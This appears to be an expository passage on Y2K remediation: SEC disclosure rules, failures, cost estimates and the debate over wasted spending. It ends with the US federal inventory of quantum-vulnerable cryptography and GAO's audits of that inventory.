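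Two of the 42 commenters wanted to let unready firms keep operating as long as they warned their clients. Others wanted to exempt small firms. The SEC refused, partly because a small broker could feed corrupted data into other firms' systems. But it excluded brokers that used computers only for tasks such as word processing and payroll.

The SEC conceded more on suppliers. Many small brokers rely on a larger clearing firm to complete their trades, and others rent their systems from a service bureau. Commenters argued that a broker could neither fix nor disprove a fault in a system it didn't control. The SEC agreed, and limited the presumptions about procedures and testing to systems that the broker had some control over. The broker still had to inquire diligently into its suppliers' readiness and make other arrangements if it was not satisfied. This was fair to the brokers, but it meant that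 a service bureau that was neither a broker nor a transfer agent did not have to meet the rule, although a clearing firm did.

The rules also required backup records so that if a firm failed, another could take over its accounts. Certain larger brokers had to keep a separate copy of their trade and securities records for the last three business days of 1999, and transfer agents had to back up their lists of shareholders.

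By 31 August, 23 broker-dealers and one transfer agent had told the SEC that they were not fully ready. All 24 later certified that they were, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999). So few reports among thousands of firms would be expected after the successful tests, but firms also had a reason to keep quiet, because admitting a problem risked closure. The SEC said in November that it was still checking the certificates for accuracy.

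### What listed companies had to tell investors

The SEC had less power over ordinary listed companies. It could require a supermarket chain to tell investors about anything likely to have a material effect on its business, but it could not order the chain to repair its tills.

SEC guidance led more companies to mention Y2K in their annual reports, but many gave few specifics. In early 1997, only 10% of annual reports contained the phrase "Year 2000". That rose to 70% after SEC staff issued guidance and then tightened it in January 1998. A task force then read the filings of 1,023 companies in 12 industries. According to IR Impact's *Millenium nightmare* (1999), 64% gave no specific timetable, 49% disclosed plans to evaluate the risk from firms they dealt with, and 22% gave an estimated cost.

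The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences*, which took effect on 4 August 1998, required a company to disclose its Y2K problem if it had not finished assessing it, or if the consequences would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences." For example, a retailer that expected to finish repairing its ordering system by June 1999 could not use the planned repair as a reason to stay silent. Unless it had clear evidence of readiness, it had to assume the system would fail and assess how much harm that would cause. It also had to assume that important suppliers would fail, unless they had assured it in writing that they expected to be ready.

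A company that met either test had to cover four subjects:

- its state of readiness, including equipment with embedded chips and its important suppliers and customers
- the cost of the work, past and future
- the risks, described as the "most reasonably likely worst case"
- its contingency plans, or the fact that it had none

SEC chairman Arthur Levitt wrote to more than 9,000 companies about the release. In December 1998, staff sent letters to 973 companies whose reports did not mention the problem. Staff also compared what 349 companies had written before and after the release.

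| Subject | Companies covering it, annual report for 1997 | Companies covering it, quarterly report to September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of computer systems | 76% | 98% |
| Exposure to other firms | 32% | 87% |
| Expected completion dates | 6% | 74% |
| Worst case | 0% | 68% |
| Estimated future cost | 19% | 60% |
| Contingency plans | 0% | 59% |
| Repair of equipment with embedded chips | 18% | 58% |
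| Cost so far | 7% | 41% |

The release probably caused much of this change, since the biggest gains were in subjects that it named and few companies had covered before. But companies also knew more about their systems by September 1998, and there was no comparison group outside the rule. The sample left out companies that had written nothing. The SEC still wanted better descriptions of worst cases and more figures for costs and suppliers' responses.

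Other studies also found uneven reporting. Cappel and Styles (1998), in *The Year 2000 Problem*, examined large organisations in three industries. All of them disclosed something, but only slightly more than half estimated the cost in dollars. Clarkson, Ferguson and Hall (2003), in *Auditor conservatism and voluntary disclosure*, found that companies audited by one of the six largest accounting firms published more about their Y2K repairs than other companies. They attribute this to large auditors protecting their reputations and avoiding lawsuits. If so, some of the differences between companies' reports came from their auditors rather than their computers.

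Mutual funds best show the limits of disclosure. Nearly 98% of 11,290 filings by investment companies mentioned Y2K, but most of the wording was generic. A typical fund said that it knew of the problem, that work was under way and that it could guarantee nothing. The funds depended on outside advisers, custodians and administrators, and the SEC's staff concluded that the funds could not verify those firms' readiness. Staff got better information from the forms that the funds' advisers had to file, which asked specific questions about the advisers' own progress.

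### How investors reacted

If investors valued the information, news about readiness should have moved share prices. *Y2K: Is There a lesson In the Bug That Did Not Bite?* (2008) tested this on banks with an event study, which compares a share's price movement around an announcement with the movement normally expected. Announcing that the problem was solved did not raise a bank's share price, but there was some evidence that investors were concerned about banks that were struggling. This makes sense if investors already assumed that most banks would be ready, as the examiners' ratings suggested, because only bad news would then have surprised them.

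*The new productivity paradox*, by Anderson, Banker and Ravindran, used a different method and got a much larger number. It estimated how the market value of Fortune 1000 companies varied with their Y2K spending on 31 March 1999, and found about $60 of value for each $1 spent. This figure should not be read as the return on fixing dates. Successful companies had more money to spend on computers in the first place, and although the model let value and spending influence each other, such models rarely remove this problem entirely. Many companies also took the opportunity to replace groups of old programs with a single new system, so investors may have been paying for the modernisation. The estimate depended on companies publishing their Y2K spending, which many would not have done without pressure from the SEC.

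### Why firms kept quiet, and the law that protected them

Companies had good legal reasons to say little about their Y2K readiness. A supplier could be sued if it told customers its product was ready and turned out to be wrong, and admitting a fault gave customers evidence for a claim. Firms that pooled test results with competitors had to worry about antitrust law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to answer Y2K questionnaires vaguely or not at all, even though other firms needed the answers to complete their own assessments.

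A 1995 law already gave listed companies a defence in private federal lawsuits over forward-looking statements, if they had attached meaningful warnings and had not knowingly lied. The SEC explained that this defence covered most Y2K predictions, such as the estimated cost of repairs, but not statements of existing fact, such as a company's inventory of hardware, software and embedded chips. Publishing an inventory therefore carried more legal risk than publishing a forecast.

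Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which covered statements about Y2K readiness, including descriptions of products, plans and test results. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that the statement was material and that its maker knew it was false, meant to deceive or was reckless about its accuracy. If a company labelled a written statement a "Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure", an opponent generally could not use it in court to prove that its contents were true, so admitting a fault became less risky. The Act also let competitors exchange information about Y2K repairs without breaking antitrust law, but it did not protect price fixing or boycotts.

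The Act protected companies' statements about Y2K, but companies remained responsible under their contracts if a product failed. It did not protect statements in SEC filings against lawsuits under the securities laws. A finance chief could therefore face different risks for sending the same paragraph to a customer and to shareholders. Wright, Mooney and Thompson (1999), in *Assessing the Risks of Y2K Reporting*, warned chief financial officers that the Act further complicated reporting rules that had already changed.

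### Scorecards for federal agencies

The 24 largest federal departments and agencies sent quarterly reports to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Each agency reported how many mission-critical systems it had, how many were already compliant, and how many it would replace, repair or retire. For the systems under repair, it also reported the share that had completed each phase of the work.

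The SEC had the stock exchanges and clearing agencies use the same format, and it published its own figures in a similar one. The figures are for spring 1999, and the SEC's are dated 1 June.

| Mission-critical systems | Total | Already compliant | To replace | To repair | To retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and NASD | 362 | 258 | 25 | 61 | 18 |
| Clearing agencies | 249 | 230 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
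| SEC's own agency-wide applications | 52 | 18 | 15 | 7 | 12 |

A table like this lets anyone see that the SEC was behind the firms it regulated. About a third of its mission-critical applications were ready, compared with 71% at the exchanges. The SEC later said it had finished work on all its systems by its target date of 31 August.

The format's weak point is its first column, because each organisation decided which of its own systems were mission-critical. The exchanges and the NASD had another 871 systems that they classed as less important, and only 302 of those were ready. Counting every system lowers their share of compliant systems from 71% to 45%. There were good reasons to fix the important systems first, and the exchanges defined the others as those not needed to process trades. But an agency under pressure could also raise its percentage by taking a late system off its mission-critical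 list without repairing it.

Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, used the agencies' reports to give each one a letter grade. The grades drew press coverage that a table of phases would not have, and they embarrassed the heads of departments near the bottom. They also carried over many of the errors in the agencies' own counts, some of them serious. The Defense Department's inspector general, for example, found that the department had reported uncertified systems as compliant.

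In Britain, by contrast, independent assessors reviewed essential services such as electricity, water and telephones for Action 2000, the body the government set up to promote Y2K preparation, before it published a result. Action 2000 rated a service blue if the assessors had found no risk of material disruption, amber if they had found some risk but there was a plan to deal with it, and red if the risk was severe. These ratings gave the public less information than the American tables about how the work was going, but they showed whether a service was likely to keep running in January, which was what most people wanted to know.

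## What the Y2K work achieved

After 1 January 2000, people in dozens of countries reported computer problems linked to the date, but none caused serious disruption. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (2000) judged in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. Critics concluded from the lack of disruption that much of the money had been wasted.

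### What failed

The most serious American failure was probably in military intelligence. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station stopped processing information from a satellite intelligence system, although the satellites still worked. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the Defense Department switched to backup procedures, met its most important needs while working below its normal peacetime level, and had the station fully running again on 3 January. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who led consulting teams on Y2K, gave a harsher account in his talk *What Really Happened in Y2K*. He said that a faulty Y2K repair had caused the failure, and that the Pentagon could process nothing for two and a half hours and then received only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days.

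Most of the other American failures were smaller. The examples below come from GAO and the Senate committee.

| Where | What went wrong | Extent or duration |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control | Wind-shear warning systems showed an error and stopped | 8 sites, about 2 hours |
| Medicare, federal health insurance mainly for older people | Claims arrived with dates in 1900 or 2099 | At least 50,475 claims by mid-February |
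| Navajo Nation police | Seven of eight dispatch servers failed | Manual dispatch until 19 January |
| Oregon benefits | A state system had a date error | Some payments a day late |
| Godiva's New York shop | All systems failed, including the tills | Under 3 hours |
| Louisiana Medicaid | A system rejected 29 February as a date | About 10 hours |

Some of these errors came directly from calculating with two-digit years. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting one film for 100 years, which works out at $2.50 a day for 36,500 days.

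The Senate committee listed Japanese faults in a weather-monitoring system at the Shika nuclear plant, in the monitoring system of the Rokkasho nuclear waste store, and in a utility's equipment for sending emergency data. Tokyo Electric Power had trouble with several systems, including one that involved the position of control rods. The committee did not say how long any of these problems lasted.

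In Britain, surveys found that about 5% of private firms had computer failures. A registry office recorded 1900 on birth certificates, and two nuclear power stations had faults in monitoring and data transfer. In one of the costlier failures, card terminals that checked four working days ahead began to refuse valid cards in December 1999, when the dates they checked reached 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

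Nobody knows how many failures there were. The Senate committee took its examples from news reports and other sources, and could not verify each one or be sure that the date had caused it. Its list includes a half-hour power cut in Nevada but gives no explanation for it. Thomas counted 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the committee listed only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants. Ordinary faults happen every week, and in January 2000 people were ready to blame them on the date.

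Organisations also had reasons to hide failures. The committee noted that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center, even though reliable news services had reported some in those countries. According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. A failed national power grid would have been very hard to hide, unlike a broken payroll system, so the committee's main finding is probably right even though its list is incomplete.

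A count of Y2K errors that starts at midnight on 1 January 2000 also leaves out earlier ones. Thomas described an insurer that sent out renewals for cover from 1996 to 1900. Companies found and corrected many such errors during the 1990s, as their systems began processing dates after 1999.

### What it cost

The largest commonly used estimate came from Gartner, a technology research firm, which predicted early on that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion on Y2K. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, called numbers in this range "pretty much guesses" in *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the Office of International Information Programs.

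Many organisations estimated their own costs by multiplying their lines of code by a price, often a dollar a line. Thomas said that repairs to mainframe code cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 and that people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the price to a few pennies a line. Any forecast that assumed a rising price would therefore have been too high.

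The US figure has a better basis. Commerce Department economists Brown and Campbell (1999) estimated in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* that American governments and businesses would spend about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or $365 per person. Koskinen said that the department had analysed the available reports of actual spending. The total also includes a forecast, since the department published it in November 1999. According to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999), the total allowed for breakdowns after the New Year. Nextgov reported in *Biggest Y2K costs behind U.S* (1999) that spending peaked in 1998 at about $32 billion.

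| Estimate | Amount | How the estimators reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, worldwide | $300–600 billion | Early forecast |
| International Data Corporation, worldwide | $320 billion, of which $134 billion in the US | The firm's own research project |
| Koskinen, worldwide | $200 billion | Doubled the US figure, assuming the US spent about half the total |
| Commerce Department, US | $100 billion | Reported spending, plus a forecast to 2001 |
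| Federal government | $8.38 billion | Agencies' own cost reports |

The federal total comes from the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), issued two weeks before the New Year. Koskinen later put the total at $8.5 billion. Agencies began with a budget of less than $3 billion, and the total rose as they discovered how long the work took. Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency money, which paid for some late repairs.

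None of these figures shows how much money was spent on fixing dates alone. Koskinen said that a significant amount went on new equipment, often because a company planned to replace an old system within two or three years and chose to do it early. The Commerce Department also said that some of the spending only brought forward investments that firms would have made anyway. It is therefore wrong to call the whole $100 billion waste or to count it all as Y2K repair, because some of it bought new computers.

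### The case that it was mostly wasted

In 1999, John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, wrote articles poking fun at the Y2K alarm, and he later published the best-known academic criticism of it. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the spending was unproductive or at least misdirected. He thought governments should have taken "fix on failure" more seriously, which means repairing a system only after something goes wrong.

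Quiggin's main evidence was that countries that prepared little did about as well as countries that prepared a lot. In *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), he complained that Australia had spent $12 billion with essentially no proper research, and called the experience of countries that had done almost nothing "clear evidence" that the authorities had overstated the risks. Small firms offer similar evidence. In *Y2K: Apocalypse averted or pointless panic?*, written 25 years after the event, he cited an American government report that called the remediation programme a success but also concluded that fixing systems only after they failed had been the right approach for small businesses.

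The forecasts for embedded chips, the small processors inside machines, strongly support him. The Senate committee recalled that in late 1998 and early 1999, people expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Koskinen thought the world had 30 to 50 billion chips. With 30 billion, the early forecast meant at least 600 million failures, and the later rate meant 300,000. Most chips turned out not to use the date.

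Quiggin blamed official incentives. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes him on a bias towards "defensive policies that minimise the risk of blame". Officials rarely get into trouble for spending too much on precautions, but they may lose their jobs for skipping a necessary one. Koskinen described company managers' incentives in much the same way, but to defend the spending. He said a manager whose systems failed in January could not have excused the failure by pointing to the money saved.

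Senior officers in the US Air Force would accept no risk. The National Academies found that one manager spent about a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not guarantee that it would never fail. The Air Force tried to rank systems by risk, but nearly everything except the highest-level command systems went through the same scrutiny. Thomas, who defends the Y2K work, said that some suppliers forced customers into needless upgrades by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

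### The case that the work was necessary

Engineers could find out how an unrepaired system would behave by moving its clock forward. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at its Sterling Heights assembly plant to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and let nobody in or out, and the time clocks needed to pay workers stopped working. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Britain's Ministry of Defence found a fault in field equipment that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. These cases can't show how common such faults were, because Thomas, who collected them, chose striking ones.

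Larger surveys help with that. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) counted more than 30,000 vulnerable systems at the Ministry of Defence, about 1,700 of them critical to its work. It reported that 35% needed fixing and 18% needed major work, but did not make clear whether these percentages covered all the systems or only the critical ones. The repairs cost about £150 million. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped without repairs, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits. The ministry and the county were justifying money they had already spent, but they had examined their systems one by one, which Quiggin had not.

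Koskinen went much further, saying that if everyone had stopped work two years before the deadline, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January 2000. This is believable, because the financial industry constantly calculates interest, ages and settlement dates. But he was comparing the actual effort with no further effort. In 1998, a government could also have told institutions to test and repair their most important systems and fix the rest only if they broke.

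Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported another defence, from Representative Stephen Horn. He argued that listed companies had also spent heavily, and that their boards would never have let them squander hundreds of millions of dollars. His argument is weakened by the fact that companies faced many of the same pressures as officials. Thomas said that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients that auditors could not approve their accounts unless their systems were certified. A board might therefore have paid for checks that it privately thought excessive.

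The reply to Quiggin's point about countries that did little is that they started late, when the work cost less. By 1999, others had already identified the equipment at risk, made suppliers correct their products, and built tools to repair old code. Thomas concluded that the early starters had in effect rescued the late ones.

Lifts are Koskinen's favourite example. People first thought that lifts might stop, but about a year of testing showed that they were fine, so a country that began work in 1999 could ignore them. In mid-1999 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure naming the few chemical plant systems at risk and explaining how to fix them. A plant manager in a country that had spent nothing could read it for free.

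### What comparing countries can show

Suppose one country starts in 1996 and pays $1.50 a line to repair 100 million lines of code, a total of $150 million. Another starts in mid-1999 and pays 5 cents a line to repair 10 million lines, a total of $500,000. Neither has a serious failure. The first country spent 300 times as much for the same result because it had ten times as much code and paid 30 times as much per line. The second country got its low price because the first had already paid for the tools, so the difference in spending does not measure how much the first country wasted.

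A simple comparison of spending and failures does not account for the effect that one country's Y2K repairs had on other countries. Multinational companies also repaired their plants abroad and pushed local suppliers to prepare.

Countries also differed in how much they relied on systems that used digital dates. Many power and telephone systems in poorer countries had analogue controls with no digital date, so they needed little work. The Senate committee thought Americans who predicted trouble abroad had known too little about this and had missed much of the repair work done in the last two months of 1999. Some organisations set their clocks back, which kept machines running without fixing them. Others put extra staff on duty and switched to manual operation.

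Still, the comparison shows that forecasts of severe disruption in countries that started late were wrong, even though some came from experts with a great deal of data. The Senate committee's February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, used Gartner forecasts that drew on a survey of 15,000 organisations in 87 countries. The late starters' good results also suggest that by 1999 a small organisation with simple systems could safely do much less than the early guidance recommended. They can't show what would have happened if the largest banks and software makers had waited too.

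A better test would compare similar organisations in one country that did and did not make repairs. Quiggin is right that hardly anyone did this research. The Senate committee's list contains a few clues. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software charged some customers twice, and a small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. GAO noted that most of the misdated Medicare claims came from providers that had not upgraded. Fix on failure was tolerable for organisations like these partly because someone else had already written the fix. A bank with millions of lines of its own code would have had no such upgrade to install.

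Quiggin's case is therefore strong for embedded chips, small firms and low-priority equipment, but weak for large institutions with old, custom-built software. Nobody has worked out how the $100 billion was divided between these two groups, so the share that was wasted is unknown.

### What the inventory did and what the repairs did

The stock exchange, the missiles and the payroll systems worked in January because programmers had changed code, replaced equipment and tested the results. An inventory alone would not have corrected any dates. Fallback plans handled some of the problems that the repairs missed. At the Energy Department's Oak Ridge site, software for tracking nuclear material began writing four-digit years into its file names, but the program that transferred the files was still set up for two-digit years. Staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape.

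The inventory guided this work. Koskinen said that before Y2K no federal agency had a complete list of its computer systems. The Defense Department did not know how many mission-critical systems it had. It used "thin line" analysis to find the systems that each main military mission could not do without, by tracing the path of information through the mission. It then tested these systems together. The housing department listed every connection between its systems and those of outside partners, ranked the connections by risk, and tested the riskiest using future dates.

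The Federal Aviation Administration shows how much this kind of direction might matter. In January 1998 GAO found that the agency had an incomplete inventory, no central Y2K management, no overall strategy and no schedule. The agency set up a strong programme office, and by September 1999 GAO judged its progress excellent. A better inventory surely helped, but the agency also changed its management and schedule, so its experience can't show how much each change contributed.

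Inventories also showed institutions that some things, such as lifts, did not need repair and that some systems were not needed at all. One region of British customs cut its local administrative systems by almost 60% without becoming less effective. Koskinen estimated that federal agencies replaced old systems with modern standard ones in 20 to 25% of cases. Agencies could have made these savings in any year, so they do not depend on whether the Y2K threat was real.

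Avoiding unnecessary repairs also avoided the new faults that repairs could cause. If Thomas is right, a repair caused the satellite failure. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix Y2K problems scrambled utility bills, and 20,000 customers got correct ones a month late. A Y2K software update put so many errors into Milwaukee's telephone directory that the publisher agreed to reprint the government listings. An institution that repaired everything, as the Air Force nearly tried to, took on more of this risk than one that ranked its systems first.

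### What lasted

For a while, many organisations understood their computers better than ever before. The US Environmental Protection Agency ended the project with a current list of its hardware, software and licences, arranged by office. The US housing department had already reused its map of systems and outside partners for several other projects. The British government reported that all its departments now had inventories and a better understanding of how their systems fitted together. Some organisations had documented old programs for the first time.

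But these gains needed upkeep, because a list of systems goes out of date whenever an organisation buys a new system or loses someone who knows why a program exists. The Senate committee worried about how fast organisations were closing their Y2K programmes and dispersing their experts. The committee itself closed on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day.

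Organisations can lose such gains. The National Academies found that the Air Force made little formal effort to use its Y2K work to improve computer security or protect critical systems, although its staff could see the connection. One official called this "a fundamental flaw" and attributed it to the Air Force's priorities. Continuity plans were especially likely to go out of date. Units had rarely reviewed them before Y2K, because staff moved often and had more urgent work, and the deadline that had forced people to improve the plans had now passed.

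GAO reported in September 2000 that the focused government-wide leadership of the Y2K effort had also faded. Recent audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies, including weak or missing plans for keeping services running. Nine months earlier, the same agencies had supposedly finished the largest continuity-planning exercise in their history. That one-time effort had not made continuity planning a lasting habit. Agencies may have planned only for the date change, or the audits may have set a higher standard.

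The White House budget office, commenting on GAO's findings, doubted that the method would transfer easily. It said Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline. It considered computer security much more complex because the threat keeps changing.

Some Y2K repairs were also temporary. Windowing uses a dividing year to assign two-digit years to the 1900s or the 2000s, so it fails when real dates pass that year. It can also cause errors when two systems with different dividing years exchange data. The Senate committee recommended replacing such fixes with permanent ones, but by then no supervisor was setting deadlines.

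### Y2K as an argument in 2026

In 2026 people still use Y2K both to argue for action and to argue against alarm. *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026), published on 2 December, used it to argue for action by suggesting how much work companies might face if they had to repair their encryption again. The article treats Y2K as a real and very large repair job. It repeats Gartner's estimate of $300 billion to $600 billion and converts it to roughly $600 billion to $1.1 trillion in today's money. Koskinen's estimate of $200 billion, adjusted at the same rate, would be a little under $400 billion. The article therefore uses the least reliable of the old estimates, though the project would be enormous even by a smaller one.

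People worried about advanced AI have also cited Y2K as a success. *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the LessWrong forum, contrasts it with the response to Covid-19 and argues that people in the Y2K work cooperated across borders to prevent a predictable disaster. The post relies on Thomas's talk, which is good evidence that engineers found serious faults but much weaker evidence that they spent the right amount finding them.

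Others use Y2K to mean a false alarm. The headline of Smith's (2026) November opinion piece, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, makes sense only to readers who remember Y2K as a scare. Its subheading, however, calls for the country to modernise "but safely", which is close to what many Y2K managers thought they were doing. The embedded chips are a fair precedent for the view that experts can overestimate a technical danger, but the Chrysler plant is not, because its managers had seen the failure themselves before they paid to prevent it.

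## The US government's inventory of vulnerable cryptography, 2022 to 2026

On 4 May 2022, twenty-two years after the date change, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10, the White House's *Promoting United States Leadership in Quantum Computing* (2022). The memorandum set a goal of reducing the quantum risk as much as feasible by 2035. It directed the White House budget office, OMB, to write rules for an inventory of the cryptography that agencies were using.

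OMB's *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) set the rules that November. Each agency had 30 days to name an official to lead the work, and until 4 May 2023 to send its first list of systems that used quantum-vulnerable cryptography. The lists went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the president, and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies defend their networks. Agencies had to send a new list every year until 2035. Within 30 days of sending each list, they also had to estimate the cost of migrating the listed systems in the following fiscal year.

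Congress made the inventory a legal requirement in December 2022 with the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Inventory of cryptographic systems; migration to post-quantum cryptography*, OMB must require each agency to keep a current inventory, ranked by priority. Because the requirement is in an act, a new president cannot withdraw it as they could a memorandum, and it has outlasted the administration in office when it passed.

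### What an agency had to list

OMB told agencies to start with their most sensitive systems, including those that contractors ran for them:

- high-impact systems, meaning those with the top federal rating for the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do
- high value assets, meaning information or systems so critical that losing them would seriously damage the agency's work
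- any other system that the agency thought especially exposed, such as a log-in system built on public-key cryptography, or one holding data that would still be sensitive in 2035

The 2035 test was included because of "harvest now, decrypt later". The inventory excluded national security systems, which have a separate programme under the NSA. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later. Agencies could also leave out their ordinary systems, which OMB expected to add later, and any cryptography that was switched off. They had to include any method that a system could still fall back on, even if only for old clients.

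OMB asked for nine items for each system. The invented entry below describes a system that stores disability claims. Its last column follows CISA's *Strategy for Migrating to Automated Post-Quantum Cryptography Discovery and Inventory Tools* (2024).

| Item | Sample entry | Can a tool collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System identifier | 0417-B | No |
| 2. Impact rating | High | No |
| 3. High value asset identifier, if any | HVA-012 | No |
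| 4. Each vulnerable method, its purpose and key length | Elliptic-curve key exchange, 256 bits, for encrypted connections; RSA, 2,048 bits, for digital signatures | In part |
| 5. Type of software package and its maker | Commercial, Vendor A | Yes, in many cases |
| 6. Operating system and version | Linux, version 8.10 of the supplier's edition | Yes, in many cases |
| 7. Who hosts the system | The agency and cloud provider B | No |
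| 8. Type of data and how long it needs protection | Medical evidence, 50 years | No |
| 9. Notes | Vendor A has given no date for a post-quantum version | No |

Agencies could send only identifiers, not names that revealed what a system did or where it was, presumably because a readable list would help an attacker choose targets.

Item 8 is the *x* in Mosca's inequality. This system's data must stay secret for 50 years, so its migration is already late unless a code-breaking machine is more than 50 years away. Migration time, *y*, is harder to get from the entry, because none of the nine items covers the other systems that exchange data with this one. If one computer uses only a new method to agree on a key and the other supports only the old one, they can't connect, and many systems are set to send nothing in that case. OMB warned in 2024 that one system that cannot migrate may hold up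 others. GAO's Y2K guide had asked agencies to record such links.

To spare agencies duplicate research, OMB called for the National Cyber Director's instructions to include a way to identify cryptography that many agencies shared, such as that in an office software suite or a cloud service.

### The first estimate of the cost

OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) gave Congress a first total for the cost of migrating the priority systems between 2025 and 2035, about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars. The National Cyber Director's office projected that figure from the agencies' own estimates. A significant part of the money would go toward replacing systems that could not run new cryptography, because the old method was built into the hardware or the machine lacked the capacity.

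OMB called the figure a rough order of magnitude and expected agencies to revise it every year. It leaves out the ordinary systems, as well as national security systems, for which the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were making separate estimates. The figure will probably rise, as the federal bill for Y2K did even though agencies knew how to recognise that fault when they found it.

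### Why cryptography is hard to find

The yearly inventory was largely manual. Someone had to find out what cryptography each piece of hardware and software used and record the details of any that was vulnerable. According to CISA, tools could collect at most three of the nine items of information, and agencies submitted the results on a spreadsheet form. OMB insisted on the manual work because a tool may not cover an agency's whole network or be compatible with every system on it.

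Software libraries are one reason vulnerable cryptography is hard to find. Programmers rarely write their own cryptography and instead call a shared library such as OpenSSL. The library contains many methods, and which one a program uses may depend on a settings file or on the computer it connects to. A list of the program's components will show that it includes OpenSSL but not which methods it uses. If the agency has the source code, a scanning tool can find where the program calls the library, but it can miss a method that an administrator chose in the settings.

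A network scanner examines live connections instead. Two computers open an encrypted connection by exchanging lists of the methods they support and settling on one, and the scanner can read that exchange. It can't detect the encryption of files on a disk or the signature a machine checks once a year when it installs an update. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic, the server's certificate is encrypted in transit, so a scanner has to open its own connection to find out what kind of signature the server uses. A scanner that only listens also misses methods that aren't used during the scan. If a server still accepts an old method for old clients but none connect that month, the scanner won't record that method, although OMB's rules count it as in use.

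Many devices, such as door readers and laboratory instruments, can't run a scanning program. Agencies usually can't look inside products from suppliers. CISA warned that tools may not find cryptography embedded in packaged software, customised applications or certain operating systems. Agencies might have to ask each vendor which algorithms and key lengths it used and keep track of the answers by hand.

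The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the federal cryptography standards, set up a laboratory network at its cybersecurity centre with cryptography discovery tools from industry partners. In December 2023 the centre published a draft plan for testing the tools' basic capabilities. Eight months later CISA, a partner in the project, still could not confirm everything the tools would detect. For example, it was unsure whether they would find algorithms in software the government had written itself.

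CISA planned a pilot that would compare what the tools found with what staff already knew about. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of what both had missed. Suppose staff find 80 uses of vulnerable cryptography, a tool finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The tool found 48 of the staff's 80, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all uses, there are about 100 in total. Staff and the tool together found 92, so both missed about 8. The number missed is likely to be higher, because cryptography inside a vendor's sealed product is hard for both to find.

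CISA published the plan in August 2024, nine months after OMB's deadline of November 2023. CISA gave itself 180 days from the start of the pilot to share results, then 360 days to build the tools into its existing monitoring programme. Agencies then had 120 days to begin planning to use them. If everyone took the full time, agencies would start planning about 22 months after the pilot began.

### What the auditors found

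In November 2024, GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* examined the strategy as a whole. The government had an end date of 2035 but no interim milestones for the migration itself and no measures of performance. It had assessed the quantum risk to 55 critical national functions, such as distributing electricity, but had not done the same for its own agencies. It also had not defined the threat precisely, for example by stating which key sizes a quantum computer would have to break and how fast. GAO attributed much of this to the lack of a single organisation in charge. It recommended that the National Cyber Director take the lead, and the Director's office neither agreed nor disagreed.

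GAO then checked whether each of the 24 largest agencies was keeping an inventory, identifying the money it needed and testing the new cryptography. No agency had fully done all of this, and only one had fully done any part of it, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). GAO finished a confidential report in September 2025 and published a shorter version, *Quantum Computing* (2026), on 6 October 2026.

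Most of the inventories left out some high-impact systems or high value assets. Some lacked data such as the operating system, one of the few items a tool can collect. Agencies told GAO they were short of cryptographic expertise, automated tools and processes for keeping the lists up to date. One department said its unclassified systems supported more than 4 million physical and virtual devices.

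The National Cyber Director's office replied that it had always meant the inventory to become more detailed each year. That explains missing details better than missing systems, since OMB had told agencies to start with the systems that most of them failed to list in full. The gaps also weaken the $7.1 billion estimate, because agencies can't have budgeted for systems they had not found.

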